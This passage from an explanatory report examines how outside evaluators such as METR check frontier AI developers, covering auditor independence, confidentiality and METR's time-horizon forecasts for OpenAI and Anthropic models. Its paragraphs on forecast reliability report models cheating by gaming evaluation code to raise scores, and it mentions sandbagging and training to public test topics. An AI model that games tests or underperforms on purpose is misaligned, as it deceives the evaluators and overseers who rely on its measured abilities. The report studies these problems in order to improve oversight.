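In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR couldn't be one because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

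METR has some protection from financial pressure. In its account of its funding, METR says that it relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. However, developers do give it a lot of free access to their models. The November disagreement is evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but the objection about authority remains because Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

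### Why developers keep information secret

Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding some of what evaluators want to know. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that its November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A full account of how Anthropic trains its models might help a less careful company catch up.

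METR accepts that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and check reports for accidental disclosures. It tries to make sharing those details safer. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", for unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see the model's outputs. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses and tests its security at least once a year.

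These precautions make it easier for a developer to show evidence to an evaluator, but the public still can't see it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that developers needn't share everything, since transparency can reduce security. It proposes that they publish their policies for handling dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers much better. Employees who know an assurance is false could then report it, even if no outside auditor had thought to check.

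A developer could also let evaluators publish which assurances they verified, without revealing the details. A competitor would learn very little from a statement such as "We read the training code and found no penalty for sandbagging-related reasoning." Readers would then know which parts of a negative result rest on evidence that someone outside the company has seen.

### The auditors due by December 31

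More evaluators may soon face these questions. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

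The commitments are voluntary. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline before an auditor had checked anything.

An auditor that relies on fees from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for its assessments. Developers could reduce this conflict of interest by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors, or by signing contracts they can't cancel after an unwelcome finding.

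The timing of access matters as much as the contract. After evaluating GPT-5, METR noted that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI could use the model internally before release and someone could have stolen the weights. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore favors periodic assessments of a whole company over tests of one model at its release. An auditor present throughout the year could see training decisions as the company makes them, instead of reconstructing them later from a checklist.

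## Do results on one model show what the next will be able to do?

Even an auditor who works inside a company all year can test only models that already exist, and a new model may be dangerous before anyone outside the company has examined it. Evaluators therefore try to predict what the next models will be able to do from the ones they can test. These predictions require the same assumptions as any test that finds no dangerous capability, plus assumptions about how the next model will differ from the last.

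### Warning signs that must come first

The safety plans that Barnett and Thiergart examined rely on precursor capabilities, abilities that evaluators expect to appear before dangerous ones. Evaluators test each new model for these precursors. If they find one, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions.

Testing for a precursor to a dangerous ability works only if a model can't gain the dangerous ability without gaining the precursor. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can write complicated ones with hidden backdoors. But Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody understands the development of abilities well enough to establish such an order rigorously. Two abilities might also appear together because both depend on the same underlying improvement.

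The precursor also has to appear early enough for the developer to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the precursor is doing 10-hour tasks. Evaluators test every six months, and the developer needs three months to install safeguards. A precursor that appears just after one test goes unnoticed until the next, so the safeguards may not be in place until nine months after it appears. If the length of task that models can do doubles every seven months, the gap between precursor and danger is 14 months, which is enough. If it doubles every four months, the gap is eight months, and the safeguards may arrive too late.

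To know how fast models will improve, evaluators have to track everything that makes them more capable. Barnett and Thiergart include training compute, architecture, data quality, training methods and other algorithmic changes. They think tracking them may be feasible if developers have to report them honestly. Evaluators would still need a reliable way to predict improvement from these factors, and in 2024 nobody had a track record of doing so.

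### What the time horizon measures

METR has since begun to build one, using a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

The task length is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the horizon, the model has a 50% chance of success.

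A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length through those two points has a slope, b, of about 0.82, and it gives the model a 16% chance on a task that takes a person 20 hours. An attacker who could make many attempts might therefore succeed on tasks far longer than the 50% horizon.

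More attempts don't always help, because some tasks are much harder for a model than others that take people just as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR expects horizons to vary greatly between subjects, so a forecast for software is weak evidence about biology.

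### How METR made its forecast

In November 2025, METR used this measure to estimate the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months. It first resampled its data, repeatedly drawing a new set of results at random from the original one, so that some results appeared several times and others not at all. For each new set, METR recalculated Codex-Max's time horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. The spread of the answers shows how much they depend on which results happened to be in the data.

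METR then extended each growth rate into the future. It started the projections 60 days before Codex-Max's release, because OpenAI might already have been using a similar model internally. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

A rough calculation shows how cautious that figure was. In the roughly 200 days from 60 days before the release to early April, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5.2 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 8.4 hours if it doubled every four. The percentile is higher because it also allows for the chance that METR had underestimated Codex-Max or the growth rate.

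Other extrapolation methods could have given a higher figure, so METR used 20 hours as its conservative limit, which confidential information from OpenAI supported. It argued that even a model with a 20-hour horizon probably couldn't make AI researchers ten times faster. At least in some areas, checking and correcting a model's code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so people would have to stop supervising most of the work to reach that speed. METR thought such a model would be too unreliable for that, especially since agents usually do worse in real work than on benchmarks.

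The forecast applied only if there was no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR didn't estimate how likely either was.

### Did the limit hold?

METR measured OpenAI's later models on a larger set of tasks, which it introduced in January 2026. The table gives the 50% time horizons on that set, with cheating counted as failure.

| OpenAI model | Release | Time horizon |
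|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No published estimate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours 18 minutes |

Every OpenAI model that METR measured by the end of April had a horizon less than half the limit. The new tasks raised Codex-Max's horizon by about 46%, so a fair comparison might mean raising the limit by the same proportion, to between 19 and 20 hours, which would widen the margin.

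This result has two gaps. METR's list had no estimate for GPT-5.5, the strongest model OpenAI released in that period. The forecast also covered models OpenAI was using internally. If Sol existed for 60 days before METR (2026) published its evaluation on June 26, OpenAI had it by late April. Sol's estimate is also below the limit, but METR doesn't consider the estimate robust.

Cheating makes the comparison less certain. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far above the limit. Doing the same for GPT-5.4 raises its horizon to about 13 hours, just under the original limit, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report.

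The tasks could barely have shown that the limit had failed. When METR made the forecast, a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task had a horizon of only about 10 hours. The larger set can measure longer horizons, but METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others would take.

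Estimates also shift when METR changes its method. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which reduced some recent horizons by 10% to 20%, according to a forum user in *tdko's shortform*. An online critique, *How to game the METR plot*, objects that only 14 of the original tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. It also says that the tasks' topics are public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps unintentionally.

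The limit held as far as anyone could measure, but one success is weak support for METR's method. A sound method's 97.5% limit would hold 39 times out of 40, but a poor method's limit might still hold half the time. Seeing the limit hold once therefore nearly doubles the odds that METR's method was the sound one.

METR's forecast was also only about OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, and METR estimated that an early version's time horizon was probably at least 16 hours. That is above the original limit, though perhaps not above the adjusted one. Anyone who used the forecast for the whole industry would have had much less room for error than the OpenAI figures suggest.

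### Models ahead of the trend

Mythos Preview was further ahead in hacking. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one scale. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

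A seven-month lead could easily invalidate a six-month forecast. In the rough calculation for Codex-Max, it would raise the projection based on a seven-month doubling time from 5.2 hours to 10.4, which is still below METR's limit, and the one based on a four-month doubling time from 8.4 hours to about 28, well above even the conservative limit of 20. These figures only illustrate the size of the jump, since Epoch AI was measuring a different skill.

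Mythos Preview also shows a limit of precursor tests. Finding flaws is a natural precursor to exploiting them, because an attacker has to find a flaw first. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and it couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was. The precursor did appear before the jump in exploitation, but it didn't show when that jump would come.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend.

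No public evidence shows that a new design caused any of these jumps. Mythos Preview may simply have been larger than Anthropic's earlier models, but there is no reliable public estimate of its training compute. If evaluators can't explain a jump after it happens, they will have difficulty predicting whether the next model will have another.

A change in training is a better-supported explanation for the faster growth since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterward. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share of developers' computing budgets, because the computing power spent on it can then grow little faster than the whole budget. If this is right, a forecaster needs to know how developers divide their computing power, which they seldom publish.

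### Can a trend cover a new design?

The best argument for extrapolation is that the trend has already held through many changes. METR's data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to the reasoning models of 2025, a period in which developers changed how they trained models, gave them tools and taught them to reason at length. Horizons still grew roughly exponentially, and METR found that a straight line or a hyperbola fitted the data much worse. The trend therefore already includes ordinary improvements in design, so a forecaster doesn't have to predict each one.

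But METR's percentile reflects only the changes in its data. Resampling shows how much the answer would vary with different tasks and results, and it can't show what would happen with a kind of model that isn't among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a break in the trend within six months, and that a break would push a model past the limit half the time. The chance of exceeding the limit is then:

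0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.25%

That is almost three times the 2.5% implied by the percentile, and most of it comes from the possibility that METR set aside. More tasks would make the 2.5% more accurate but would not change the rest.

METR has stated this condition openly, and an earlier forecast used a stricter version. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, it considered only "incremental" development, meaning improvements no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in architecture. METR later acknowledged that this definition risks being circular, because a forecast limited to small improvements gives no warning of a large one. It now prefers to define the period a forecast covers by calendar time or computing power.

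The argument from smooth progress justifies short-term forecasts for models built and trained much like the last ones. It is much weaker for a model that reasons mainly in hidden states or keeps learning after release, because the leading models that produced the trend didn't work that way. Evaluators can't tell which kind of model is coming unless the developer tells them, so METR wants future forecasts to draw on developers' plans and on systems that would detect a break in the trend early.

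Testing snapshots during training would help if evaluators keep doing it. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Evaluators who had tested only the early snapshot would have underestimated the finished model.
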